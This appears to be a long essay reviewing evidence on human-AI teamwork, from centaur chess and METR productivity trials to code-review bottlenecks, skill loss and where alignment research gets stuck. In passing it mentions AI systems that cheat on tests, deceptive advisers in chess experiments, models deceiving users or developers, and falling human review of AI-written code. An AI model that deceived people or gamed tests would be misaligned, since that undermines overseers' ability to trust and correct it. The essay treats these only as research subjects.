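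Agreement with Stockfish therefore partly measures taste in moves. This problem was worse in Regan's earlier version, which graded the games with the engine Rybka 3, because many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. At the time of the tournaments, Stockfish existed only as an ancestor called Glaurung, so few teams could have been copying it. But a team that consults several engines may drift towards moves that most engines rate highly, and a later engine would probably rate those moves highly too.

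Other biases work against the centaurs. Their poor showing on error was due to one set of engine matches, known as CEGT, which did much better on these measures than the other computer events. The CEGT matches that Regan highlights gave each engine 180 minutes for its first 60 moves, while the freestyle tournaments gave each team between 75 and 120 minutes. Regan later added engines from the five years after the last freestyle event, so the centaurs were also compared with newer programs, some closely related to the examiner. They still led on move match.

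Engines could also enter freestyle events alone, so the freestyle group was not purely centaurs. The data are consistent with a modest advantage for human help in those years, but they do not show that centaurs outclassed the engines.

### When choosing between two players pays

A human may be able to improve on a stronger chess engine by knowing when to trust it. Shoresh and Loewenstein studied this possibility with simulated teams. The "human" was Maia, a program trained to imitate human games, here at the level of a strong club player rated 1900. Its partner was Leela, which was trained by playing against itself, without any human games.

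On each turn, both programs recommended a move. If they agreed, the team played that move; otherwise a third program, the manager, chose one of the two. The manager could not suggest its own move, so any gain over the better program had to come from choosing well between the two recommended moves.

Each team played 1,000 games against a fixed version of Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong, averaging 0.40 and 0.35 points per game when playing alone. Synergy is therefore the team's average score minus Maia's 0.40.

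| How the manager chose | Team's score | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | between 0.35 and 0.40 | none |
| A strong engine's judgement, shallow search | 0.48 | +0.08 |
| The same engine at its best setting | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| A network trained on the two players' results | 0.54 | +0.14 |
| An "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 | +0.40 |

Searching more deeply did little to improve the strong engine as a manager. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself but scored barely above 0.50 as a manager. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it probably evaluated each move as though it would also play the moves that followed. It might approve a sacrifice that wins only if followed by ten precise moves, which Maia and Leela would then have to find.

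The trained manager was given only the position, not the two recommended moves. It was trained on thousands of positions in which the researchers had tried both moves and played out the games. It learned to estimate which player does better in which kind of position, and this was more useful than the engine's superior chess skill.

That knowledge was hard to put into words. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions in which the manager chose Maia with those in which it chose Leela, using familiar features such as the number of pieces, pawn structure and king safety. No single feature made much difference. A manager that used a simple weighted sum of the features always picked the same player, but a deep network given the same features achieved synergy. If human centaurs relied on something similar, that may explain why they had trouble describing how they won.

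The researchers then kept Maia as it was and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, each against a stronger opponent. Both kinds of manager still beat Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the other two. The oracle continued to find large gains, so Maia could still help much stronger partners. But the oracle rarely called on Maia, so Maia's useful suggestions were few, and the other managers could not tell them from its many inferior ones.

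The oracle's score is not a realistic target, because the oracle had access to the opponent's exact reply to every move. The experiment also involved no humans, and the manager could only pick one of two finished recommendations, whereas a real centaur could ask an engine to re-examine the position. The experiment still fits what happened in chess, where the human's contribution became harder to detect as engines improved. It also shows that a somewhat weaker member can improve the team if something in the team can identify when to follow its recommendations.

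### Does a human still add anything?

Correspondence chess is the best place to see whether human judgement still adds to a strong engine, because players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, even in its world championship, because it can't stop people using them at home.

Most of the games are now draws. Jon Edwards, an American who became world champion in 2022, reportedly won only two games in the final and drew the rest. In one of the wins his opponent entered the wrong move by mistake, and in the other his opponent withdrew from the tournament.

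Edwards still thinks that he contributed something. He has said that planning is the key and that computers do not do it well. In one game he wanted to force his opponent to advance a pawn one square before 50 moves passed without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed a draw. It took him 38 moves, and he says no computer would have found the sequence. That is 76 half-moves, well past the depth at which an engine's search normally becomes sparse. Other correspondence players describe contributing earlier in the game, such as by finding a mistake in a published opening and steering an opponent towards it.

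Engines have blind spots. Shoresh and Loewenstein point to collections of strange chess problems that defeat superhuman programs, although people can solve them by reasoning. They also describe a Go program that researchers trained to beat a superhuman one by exploiting its weaknesses. Ordinary human players could easily beat this new program. Kasparov said in 2017 that he was still confident a centaur with the right operator could outperform the best machine.

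Sceptics can reply that Edwards' game with the 38-move manoeuvre was a draw, like the others. Winning a championship because an opponent made a typing error shows care, but not better chess. The survival of correspondence chess is also weak evidence, since people may enjoy it or overrate their own part even if they do not improve on the engine's moves. And a player who has some influence on the result might do as well by putting the same effort into getting faster computers. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine entry came first and the best centaur came third.

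Even choosing between engines no longer needs a person. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, the human usually contributed this choice more than chess judgement. The post describes a Google DeepMind system that combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, the company's self-taught chess program, each trained to favour a different strategy. The group did better than AlphaZero alone, both in play and on puzzles that are easier for people than for engines. When one approach got stuck, the program switched to another, so it still benefited from the diversity that had made centaurs strong.

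The dispute is hard to settle because so many games are drawn. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, a human who improves on the engine's play will usually get the same result as one who adds nothing. A direct test would give the same engine, hardware and thinking time to two groups, one of expert correspondence players and one of novices who only enter the engine's moves. It would also need starting positions uneven enough to produce wins and losses. Little research has looked for this kind of effect. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 recent studies of chess and found that only seven measured whether humans and machines complement each other.

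On present evidence, a human probably adds almost nothing to an engine's choice of moves at ordinary speeds. In correspondence chess, the human may help slightly, mainly in openings and very long plans.

### Three periods, and whether other fields will have them

People who write about the future of AI often divide this history into three periods. In the first, the human was ahead, and a weak engine had little to offer a strong player. In the second, a human and an engine working together were ahead of either alone. In the third, the engine became as good as the team. Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, quotes Kasparov describing the period of real competition in his contest with the machines as "a tiny dot on the historical timeline". The team's period lasted longer than that contest, but not by much. By 2013, fifteen years after León, the economist Tyler Cowen found it hard to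 see any major advantage in a centaur over an engine alone.

The end of the second period follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a human overrules the engine and is right with probability *p*. Being right gains *g* pawns and being wrong loses *l*. Overruling the engine pays only if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

which means that *p* must exceed *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*). If gains and losses are the same size, the human has to be right more than half the time. Ten such decisions worth 0.2 pawns each, six of them right, bring in a net 0.4 pawns. With a better engine, perhaps only one in ten is right, and the human now costs the team 1.6 pawns. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention at this stage an "asymmetric error channel", because it has many more chances to do harm than good.

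In the third period, a team plays exactly as well as the engine if the human is disciplined enough to stop overruling it, and worse if the human is overconfident.

The general argument is that other fields will go through the same periods, each at its own time. Machines rarely become good at every part of a job at once. While a machine is still weak at some parts, a person can cover for it, and the two together should do better than either alone. The reason for pairing them disappears as the machine gets better at those parts. If alignment research follows this pattern, researchers working with AI will be able to outperform either alone for only a limited time, and they would be wise to prepare for that period.

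The first part of the argument seems sound, but the rest may not carry over as well to alignment research. There may be no middle period in which a human with an AI beats the AI alone. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who worked with a machine better than they were usually made its results worse, and in one trial of automated alignment research, human direction did not improve the results. Chess players could learn when their engine was unreliable because they played hundreds of games, each with a clear result, but a researcher who overrules an AI system about whether another system is honest may never find out who was right.

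Chess is also a single task with fixed rules. Research consists of many tasks, so a field could be in all three periods at once, with machines already better at writing code while people are still better at choosing problems. Ciancarini and Pareschi expect the human's role to shift rather than disappear, from choosing moves to setting up, selecting and supervising the machines. In chess, that shift kept people useful for a while longer, but the DeepMind system suggests that the new role can be automated too.

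We can infer little from how long humans with engines beat engines alone in chess about how long a similar period would last in other fields, because it depended on how quickly engines improved and how much time players had for each move. The engines also had no reason to mislead players, though they could be wrong, unlike the deceptive advisers that researchers have since tested in chess games.

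### Learning from engines

An engine can also help players in ordinary tournaments, where they can't consult a computer, but only through what they learned from it beforehand. In Krakauer's terms, an engine used this way is a complementary artifact, like an abacus that the user has learned to do without.

According to Kasparov, chess software let a child with a home computer practise against a top-level opponent without a professional trainer, which helped countries with few coaches produce strong players. His example was Magnus Carlsen of Norway, whom he was then coaching. He also credits databases of millions of games with letting young players quickly absorb patterns that had once taken many years to learn. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. By 2010, younger players had broken his record twenty times, and Sergey Karjakin had earned the title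 at 12.

These dates fit the spread of chess software, but other things changed in the same years, including the number of tournaments where a young player could earn the title. Kasparov's account also does not separate the effect of playing against an engine from the effect of studying a database.

He also thinks engines changed how people judge a move. An engine evaluates moves without regard to established theory, and players who train with one have become more willing to accept an ugly move if it works. Anyone can test such a move by playing it against the engine, so players don't have to take the engine's evaluation on trust.

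Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a more deliberate form of teaching, in which Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero that people could learn. A concept here is a recurring pattern in the numbers that the program computes when it evaluates positions. The researchers kept concepts that contained something absent from human games and seemed possible to teach, then gave four leading grandmasters example positions of these concepts to study. The grandmasters did better after studying them than before.

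This is a small study, and some of the gain may come from practice with unusual positions. But the participants were among the people with the least left to learn from other humans, and they appear to have learned something from a machine. Unlike ordinary coaching, the method didn't require anyone to put the concept into words first. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that such a study can show augmentation but not synergy, because it measures how much a person has learned, and the machine alone has no corresponding score.

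Go offers evidence on a larger scale. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality rose significantly after superhuman Go programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves became better. Some of the improvement could be memorisation, since professionals can learn a program's openings without understanding them. The study also cannot rule out other causes, because it compares play before and after the programs arrived. Still, the professionals played these games without a program's help.

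## What tools do to the speed and skill of their users

Chess and Go players can study with a program and then compete without it, but researchers usually use their tools while they work. Since 2022, those tools have increasingly been language models. Most of the evidence on how these models affect people's work comes from programming, where nearly every step leaves a dated record. Alignment researchers also write a lot of code, though it is rarely the hardest part of their work to judge.

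### How much one faster step speeds up the whole

A tool that speeds up one step leaves the others as slow as they were. Suppose that a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − *p* for the unchanged part and *p* ÷ *s* for the rest, so the whole becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors would speed up computers less than people hoped. The limit of a little under sevenfold on Licklider's thinking is the case where *p* is 0.85 and the machine is instantaneous.

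If a researcher spends 30 per cent of their time coding, a tool that makes coding ten times faster makes their research as a whole about 1.37 times faster (1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.03)). Even a tool that wrote all the code instantly would make it only about 1.43 times faster.

If a broader set of tools made every part of research instant except choosing the question, and choosing took 25 per cent of the original time, research would go four times faster. Further gains could come only from speeding up the choice. Halving the time it takes would make research eight times faster than it was originally.

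The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but Engelbart expected a good tool to change that mix. If experiments took almost no time, a researcher might try five questions instead of deliberating over which one to pursue, and so spend less time choosing as well. A tool can also add new work, which with language models is mainly checking their output.

### When checking costs more than it saves

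Writing a prompt and checking the answer take time whether or not the answer is any good. Call that time *c*, the time to do the task by hand *T*, and the tool's success rate *q*. Assume for now that checking is perfect, so the user keeps every good answer, throws away every bad one, and does the task by hand whenever the tool has failed. The average time per task is then *c* + (1 − *q*) × *T*, which is less than *T* only if

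*c* < *q* × *T*

If a task takes 60 minutes by hand and prompting and checking take 25, a success rate of 0.5 is just enough to save time. The tool saves 30 minutes of work on average, so the average time falls to 55 minutes. At a success rate of 0.4, it saves only 24 minutes of work, and the user ends up a minute slower than with no tool. The tool may still feel faster, because two tasks in five take 25 minutes instead of an hour, and those are probably the ones people remember.

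Users miss some wrong answers when they check a tool's work, which makes the tool appear to save more time. Suppose the success rate is 0.5 and the user misses one wrong answer in five. Out of 100 tasks, the tool gets 50 right, the user catches and redoes 40 failures, and 10 wrong answers go through. The average working time is now 25 + 0.4 × 60 = 49 minutes, so the tool appears to save 11 minutes per task, compared with 5 if the user caught every error.

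If users accept one error in every ten tasks, and each error later takes more than 110 minutes to fix, the repairs cancel the 11 minutes saved per task (leaving aside any mistakes the users would have made by hand). A wrong conclusion about whether an AI system is honest could do far more harm than the loss of 110 minutes. It might also never be discovered, in which case measurements of working time would miss it.

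### Speed as measured and speed as felt

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has made the most careful attempt to time people with and without AI on their real work. Its study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, averaging two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

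| Effect of allowing AI on completion time | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval on the measured slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so its size is uncertain. The developers also timed themselves. But they had defined each task before the coin flip, so they could not make AI look productive by splitting one task into several, as they could in a study that counts output.

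Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other ten. The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged over a million lines of code, had strict standards, and were already familiar to the people working on them. The researchers stated that they were not claiming AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would fail in the same setting.

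Those models and the 19 per cent figure are now long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is less dated. People who had just done the work misjudged the tool's effect by about 40 percentage points, and were wrong about whether it had helped or hindered them.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (the interval runs from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger, mainly because people had become unwilling to work without AI:

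- Some developers refused to join, since they would have had to do half their tasks without it.
- Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided anything that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours otherwise.
- Some left tasks unfinished when the coin flip went against AI.
- Those running several agents at once worked on other things while they waited, and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

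METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to the refusals. The refusals are still some evidence that AI helps, since people rarely give up $50 an hour to keep a tool they find useless. But the developers in the first trial also thought, wrongly, that AI was helping them.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

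When a tool changes what people choose to do, their speed can increase more than the value of their work. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, the researcher does 36 hours of ordinary work and spends four hours on a website that would have taken 120. All this would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher is 156 ÷ 40 = 3.9 times as fast. But nobody would have spent 120 hours on that website, and if it is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, the week has produced no extra value.

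These are all self-reports, and METR gives several reasons to doubt them. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could find public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and their views may be unusual. The median respondent also put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown, though with different people on different tasks.

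AI probably does make experienced programmers faster now. METR thinks so as well, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for how much.

### Where the extra code goes

Code is useful only once it becomes part of something people run. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, developers record changes in small bundles called commits, submit groups of commits to colleagues for review as a pull request, and eventually package the project as a numbered release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured each stage for more than 100,000 developers, using GitHub's public data and Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI.

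The figures below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Part of the drop after the first row may be simply because AI writes long-winded code. The fall from 2.8 for commits to 1.3 for releases is harder to explain that way. Demirer and colleagues attribute this second fall to the human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch.

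In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much the gain shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Zero means it can't replace it at all, and they estimate 0.25. For example, in a single stage where the two inputs start out equal and have equal weight, and human effort stays fixed, increasing the incoming code to *x* times its old level multiplies the stage's output by (½ *x*<sup>−3</sup> + ½)<sup>−1/3</sup>. Twice as much code gives 21 per cent more output, and an unlimited amount gives 26 per cent. Amdahl's law predicts larger gains because it assumes that people move the time they save to the remaining steps.

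The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and people chose when to adopt a tool. Still, the overall pattern is hard to dismiss because it holds for each generation of tools. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers concluded that a tool's benefit depends on whether it eases constraints at later stages of the work.

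*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a constraint developed at one company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

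He et al. compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated the gain linked to AI at 1.46 times. Two stricter methods found that adopting AI raised output by an average of only 14 and 18 per cent, though the second result was not statistically significant. The researchers think these averages understate a gain that grows with use. When developers adopted AI, output rose by 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones. The smaller rise could have been due to chance, which is consistent with the slowdown METR found on mature projects.

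The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company spent less time checking each change and accepted the risk of missing more errors. Quality did not drop suddenly. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick fix. But these measures detect only problems that someone notices soon, so they would miss a slow loss of understanding of the code or a flaw that no test exercises. The company's target, the number of merged pull requests, did not measure any of this.

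The same thing seems to be happening in the code used to build and study AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, much as in early 2024, before coding agents. The rate was typically about eight points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, though that gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. For a group labelled "fleet operators", who automate most heavily, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Since their rate was already lower before coding agents, AI can account for only part of the difference between them and other contributors.

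### Handing over a part instead of an answer

Reviewers have this work because the machine usually produces a whole answer and a person approves it. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Most of the tasks were decisions between fixed options, and on those the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a synergy of −0.27. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, synergy averaged +0.19. That average comes from only 34 measurements and is not reliably above zero, but it is reliably higher than the figure for decisions.

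Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains a lot of routine filling-in, which a machine can do while the person supplies the idea. If so, planning the split in advance and giving each side the sub-tasks it does better should help. Only three of the 106 experiments had tried this. Their average synergy was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, which is too wide to conclude anything.

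Vaccaro and colleagues had more evidence for their later analysis of generative systems. Experiments in which people and AI handled different sub-tasks showed more augmentation and more synergy than the rest. People also gained more when the AI explained itself, although explanations had made no detectable difference in the 2024 analysis. The researchers treat these findings as leads for further experiments, since studies that divide the labour may differ from the others in many ways. The sub-task result is consistent with the checking condition, because a person who hands over a part that is quick to check has a small *c*, while a person who receives a finished argument may have to think it all through again.

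### What happens to the user's own skill

Studies of school calculators are a poor guide to the effects of language models. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages don't show whether people learn from working with AI or forget what they knew.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI assistants with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised mathematics with GPT Base, an ordinary chat assistant. A second used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only the usual materials, such as textbooks. Pupils got better results while they had AI. After the researchers took it away, the GPT Base group got grades 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it, while the GPT Tutor group largely avoided this loss.

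Most pupils with GPT Base just asked for the answer, according to PsyPost, and the answer was right only 51 per cent of the time. The pupils may have done badly partly because they copied mistakes. A more accurate model would give them fewer mistakes to copy, but even less reason to work through a problem themselves.

People can also learn from a model's help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, against 1.85 per cent for those who got no help. Those who got help written by human tutors improved slightly less than the ChatGPT group, though the difference could be due to chance.

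*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI and worse once they lost it, and they were also more likely to give up. Liu attributes this to AI getting people used to immediate answers, which leaves them with less experience of struggling through a problem. If the effect lasts beyond the experiment, it is worrying for research, where people may be stuck for months.

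AI assistance can impair professionals' learning too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and were told to work as fast as possible. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

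The developers with AI scored 17 per cent lower than those without it (*d* = 0.74) and were not significantly faster. Some spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them without help. The researchers watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six groups.

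| How the developer used the assistant | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then worked to understand the code | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 | 65% |
| Handed over the whole task | 19.5 | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 | 24% |

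Developers who worked in the first three ways kept thinking, and took at most a few minutes longer than those who handed everything over. Repeated debugging by AI was the slowest method and the worst for learning. But the study split about 26 people into six groups, so each average comes from only a handful of developers. The developers also chose their own way of working, so those who asked good conceptual questions may have been better programmers to begin with. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence that how people use AI matters, because the researchers assigned the way each group used it.

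All these people were learning something new, and most of the tests came soon after. A researcher who already knows a subject might lose much less. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cautions that nobody has shown that AI erodes skills across a whole population. Fan adds that existing data cannot settle the question, because companies record what people do with AI but not what they can do without it.

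Shen and Tamkin worry that people are failing to learn the skills they need to supervise AI. This loss would be hard to spot from the outside, because a user who catches fewer mistakes can also work faster. In the earlier example, the user missed one bad answer in five and averaged 49 minutes per task. If that user's grasp of the subject weakens until two bad answers in five get through, the average falls to 43 minutes because there are fewer failures to redo, but the number of wrong results doubles from 10 in every 100 to 20.

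Only a test without the tool would show the difference. Fan proposes linking records of people's AI use, with their consent, to independent tests of what they can do alone. The AI would give different people answers, hints, feedback or an assessment of their own attempt. A research group could run a small, similar test by having its members check some results unaided, including a few in which a colleague has planted errors.

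## Where alignment research gets stuck

In 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most AI tools proposed for alignment research speed up the wrong step. His bottleneck is finding the right operationalisation, which means turning a vague idea into a mathematical definition or a measurement he can work with. By Amdahl's law, a tool that speeds up only the other steps can't help him much.

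Alignment research can get stuck on vague ideas such as deception. If researchers count every false reply as deceptive, they include honest mistakes. If they count replies that contradict what the model says elsewhere, they miss a model that lies consistently. They could count replies that contradict what the model has worked out internally, but even if they could read those internal conclusions, they would miss statements that are true but misleading. A team that chooses a poor definition may spend months measuring something other than deception.

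Wentworth considered four kinds of tool:

- An idea generator supplies random ideas, which he already has in plenty.
- A coding assistant is useful, but coding an experiment takes him hours to days, while working out which experiment would be worth running takes weeks to months.
- A theorem prover can tell him that his definitions don't lead to the result he wants, but not how close they come.
- A model trained to turn vague ideas into formal ones is aimed at the right step. But he expects its makers to train it on poor examples, because they don't know what a good operationalisation looks like.

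If a researcher spends 30 days deciding what to test and two days coding the experiment, a tool that coded it instantly would make the work only about 7 per cent faster.

He thinks the trouble with the fourth tool is a general one. Most people who try to build tools for alignment research have almost no experience of its hard problems, and he suspects that many turn to tools to avoid those problems. He compares them to founders who make products for laboratory biologists without having worked in a laboratory. He guesses that this lack of experience cuts the chance of making something really useful about tenfold, even for those who study their users carefully. He advises them to do alignment research until they have made some progress, and then build for one researcher or a handful.

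Wentworth finds it plausible that tools could double the speed of research on the hard problems or, optimistically, make it five to ten times faster. These guesses are about the slow steps, not coding or writing in general. He expects a limit because the person using a tool still has to do the most important reasoning. He thinks a five- to tenfold gain would be about as hard to achieve as reliably producing researchers of the calibre of pre-war Nobel laureates. Both would require identifying what the best researchers do, much of which those researchers can't easily describe.

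One reader replied that idea generators could help because people tend to keep thinking in the direction they started in, and a stream of loosely related suggestions might redirect them. Wentworth answered that nearly all random ideas violate some known constraint on a solution. Another reader pointed out that finding an operationalisation depends partly on knowing what mathematics exists. The researchers behind infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty, had worked out some results that turned out to exist already in another field. This seems the stronger reply, because a tool that matched half-formed ideas to existing mathematics would help with the step Wentworth calls slow.

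A third reader thought that inexperience makes success 30 to 80 per cent less likely, not 90, but was even more doubtful about large gains. This reader couldn't name any product that had tripled the speed of research, and suggested asking anyone who claims to have one whether they would rather work nine hours without it or three hours with it.

Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so Wentworth's remarks about particular tools are dated. His argument about the slow step depends less on how good the models are.

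### What researchers say about their own work

The best evidence on whether other researchers get stuck in the same place is a small survey of 22 people, *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment research* (Thibodeau, Kirchner and colleagues, 2022). Respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, but individuals differed a great deal. One spent 60 per cent of the time thinking alone. Another spent 45 per cent writing and editing blog posts, much of it working out ideas. When working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, a third respondent spent 70 to 75 per cent of the time coding and debugging.

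A tool that made coding instant would speed up that third person's interpretability work by a factor of 3.3 to 4, a far larger gain than Wentworth would get. A fourth respondent spent half their time programming experiments and 15 per cent developing ideas, but thought the ideas probably had the most impact. The time spent on a step is therefore an imperfect guide to its importance.

Some answers support Wentworth directly. One respondent found it very hard to devise concrete experiments that would advance the theory rather than replace the real question with an easier one. Another said the biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was any good. Others complained about having too much to read, slow coding, and the difficulty of turning an intuition into a suitable mathematical model.

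When asked to assume that the proposed tools would work, many respondents strongly agreed that they would benefit from having AI versions of their favourite alignment researchers comment on their drafts. In effect, they wanted more good judgement, but they could not easily have checked whether the AI versions' judgement was as good as the researchers' own.

The survey had few respondents, and Thibodeau and colleagues used GPT-3, an early language model, to summarise their free-form answers. Coding has also become much faster since 2022, so the steps that Wentworth describes probably take up a larger share of research time now. In *What open source tooling does AI safety research need right now*, Degen (2026) announced a new survey, to run until 1 September 2026, because the field had changed so much.

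Degen hopes to collect experienced researchers' wishes and pass them to newcomers who want to build something useful. This would partly answer Wentworth's objection, since the newcomers would at least start from a confirmed need. But researchers can only ask for what they can describe. Degen's model of success is TransformerLens, a software library for studying the insides of language models, which Neel Nanda built because the existing tools for his own research frustrated him. That history fits Wentworth's advice better than Degen's plan.

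Researchers may also misjudge what slows them down, just as the programmers in METR's study misjudged how AI affected their speed. For surveys on the automation of AI research, METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity rather than the individuals doing the work.

Speed may matter more in experimental work than Wentworth's account suggests. In Hughes and Perez's *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Perez gives 70 per cent of the weight to "getting ideas to work quickly" when he describes what makes a strong collaborator. If an experiment takes an hour, running it may be the quickest way to find out whether it was worth running, provided the researcher can recognise a good result.

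### What people can judge

An AI system might eventually find the operationalisations itself. Wentworth's limit would then no longer apply, because a person would not be doing the key reasoning, but someone would still have to judge whether the operationalisations were good. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it.

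| Kind of work | Example from alignment | How people judge it | How well they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a number up (or down) | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests | By reading the number | Very well |
| Ordinary empirical science | Finding out why the model cheats | By experiment, prediction and sometimes mathematics | Fairly well |
| Conceptual research | Working out how a future system might come to deceive its developers | By thinking and arguing | Poorly |

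A number can be easy to read and still be the wrong one. Empirical scientists also face vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record on these questions because experiments and formal methods keep correcting them. The record is weaker where such checks are scarce, as when economists can't run controlled experiments. In philosophy, futurism and some political debates, people argue and reach a view but never find out who was right, and disagreements persist.

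The boundary between conceptual and empirical work can move. Researchers once discussed deceptive models purely in theory, but can now test some of the same hypotheses on real models. Carlsmith counts work as conceptual only if nobody can test it before having to rely on it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls under empirical science because people could check its predictions.

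The alignment researcher Jan Leike draws a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost everyone can recognise one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people tend to make the same mistake in judging the result, so that asking more people doesn't help.

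### One project from question to conclusion

Suppose a team wants to know whether a probe can detect when a model is deceiving its users. A probe is a small program that reads the numbers inside a model while the model writes a reply, and estimates from them whether the reply is deceptive. The project and its results are invented, but the steps are typical.

In the table, a step resembles arithmetic if it has an agreed answer that people can check without trusting whoever produced it. It resembles chess if nobody can work out the best choice in advance, but clear results come back quickly and often enough to show whose suggestions are worth following.

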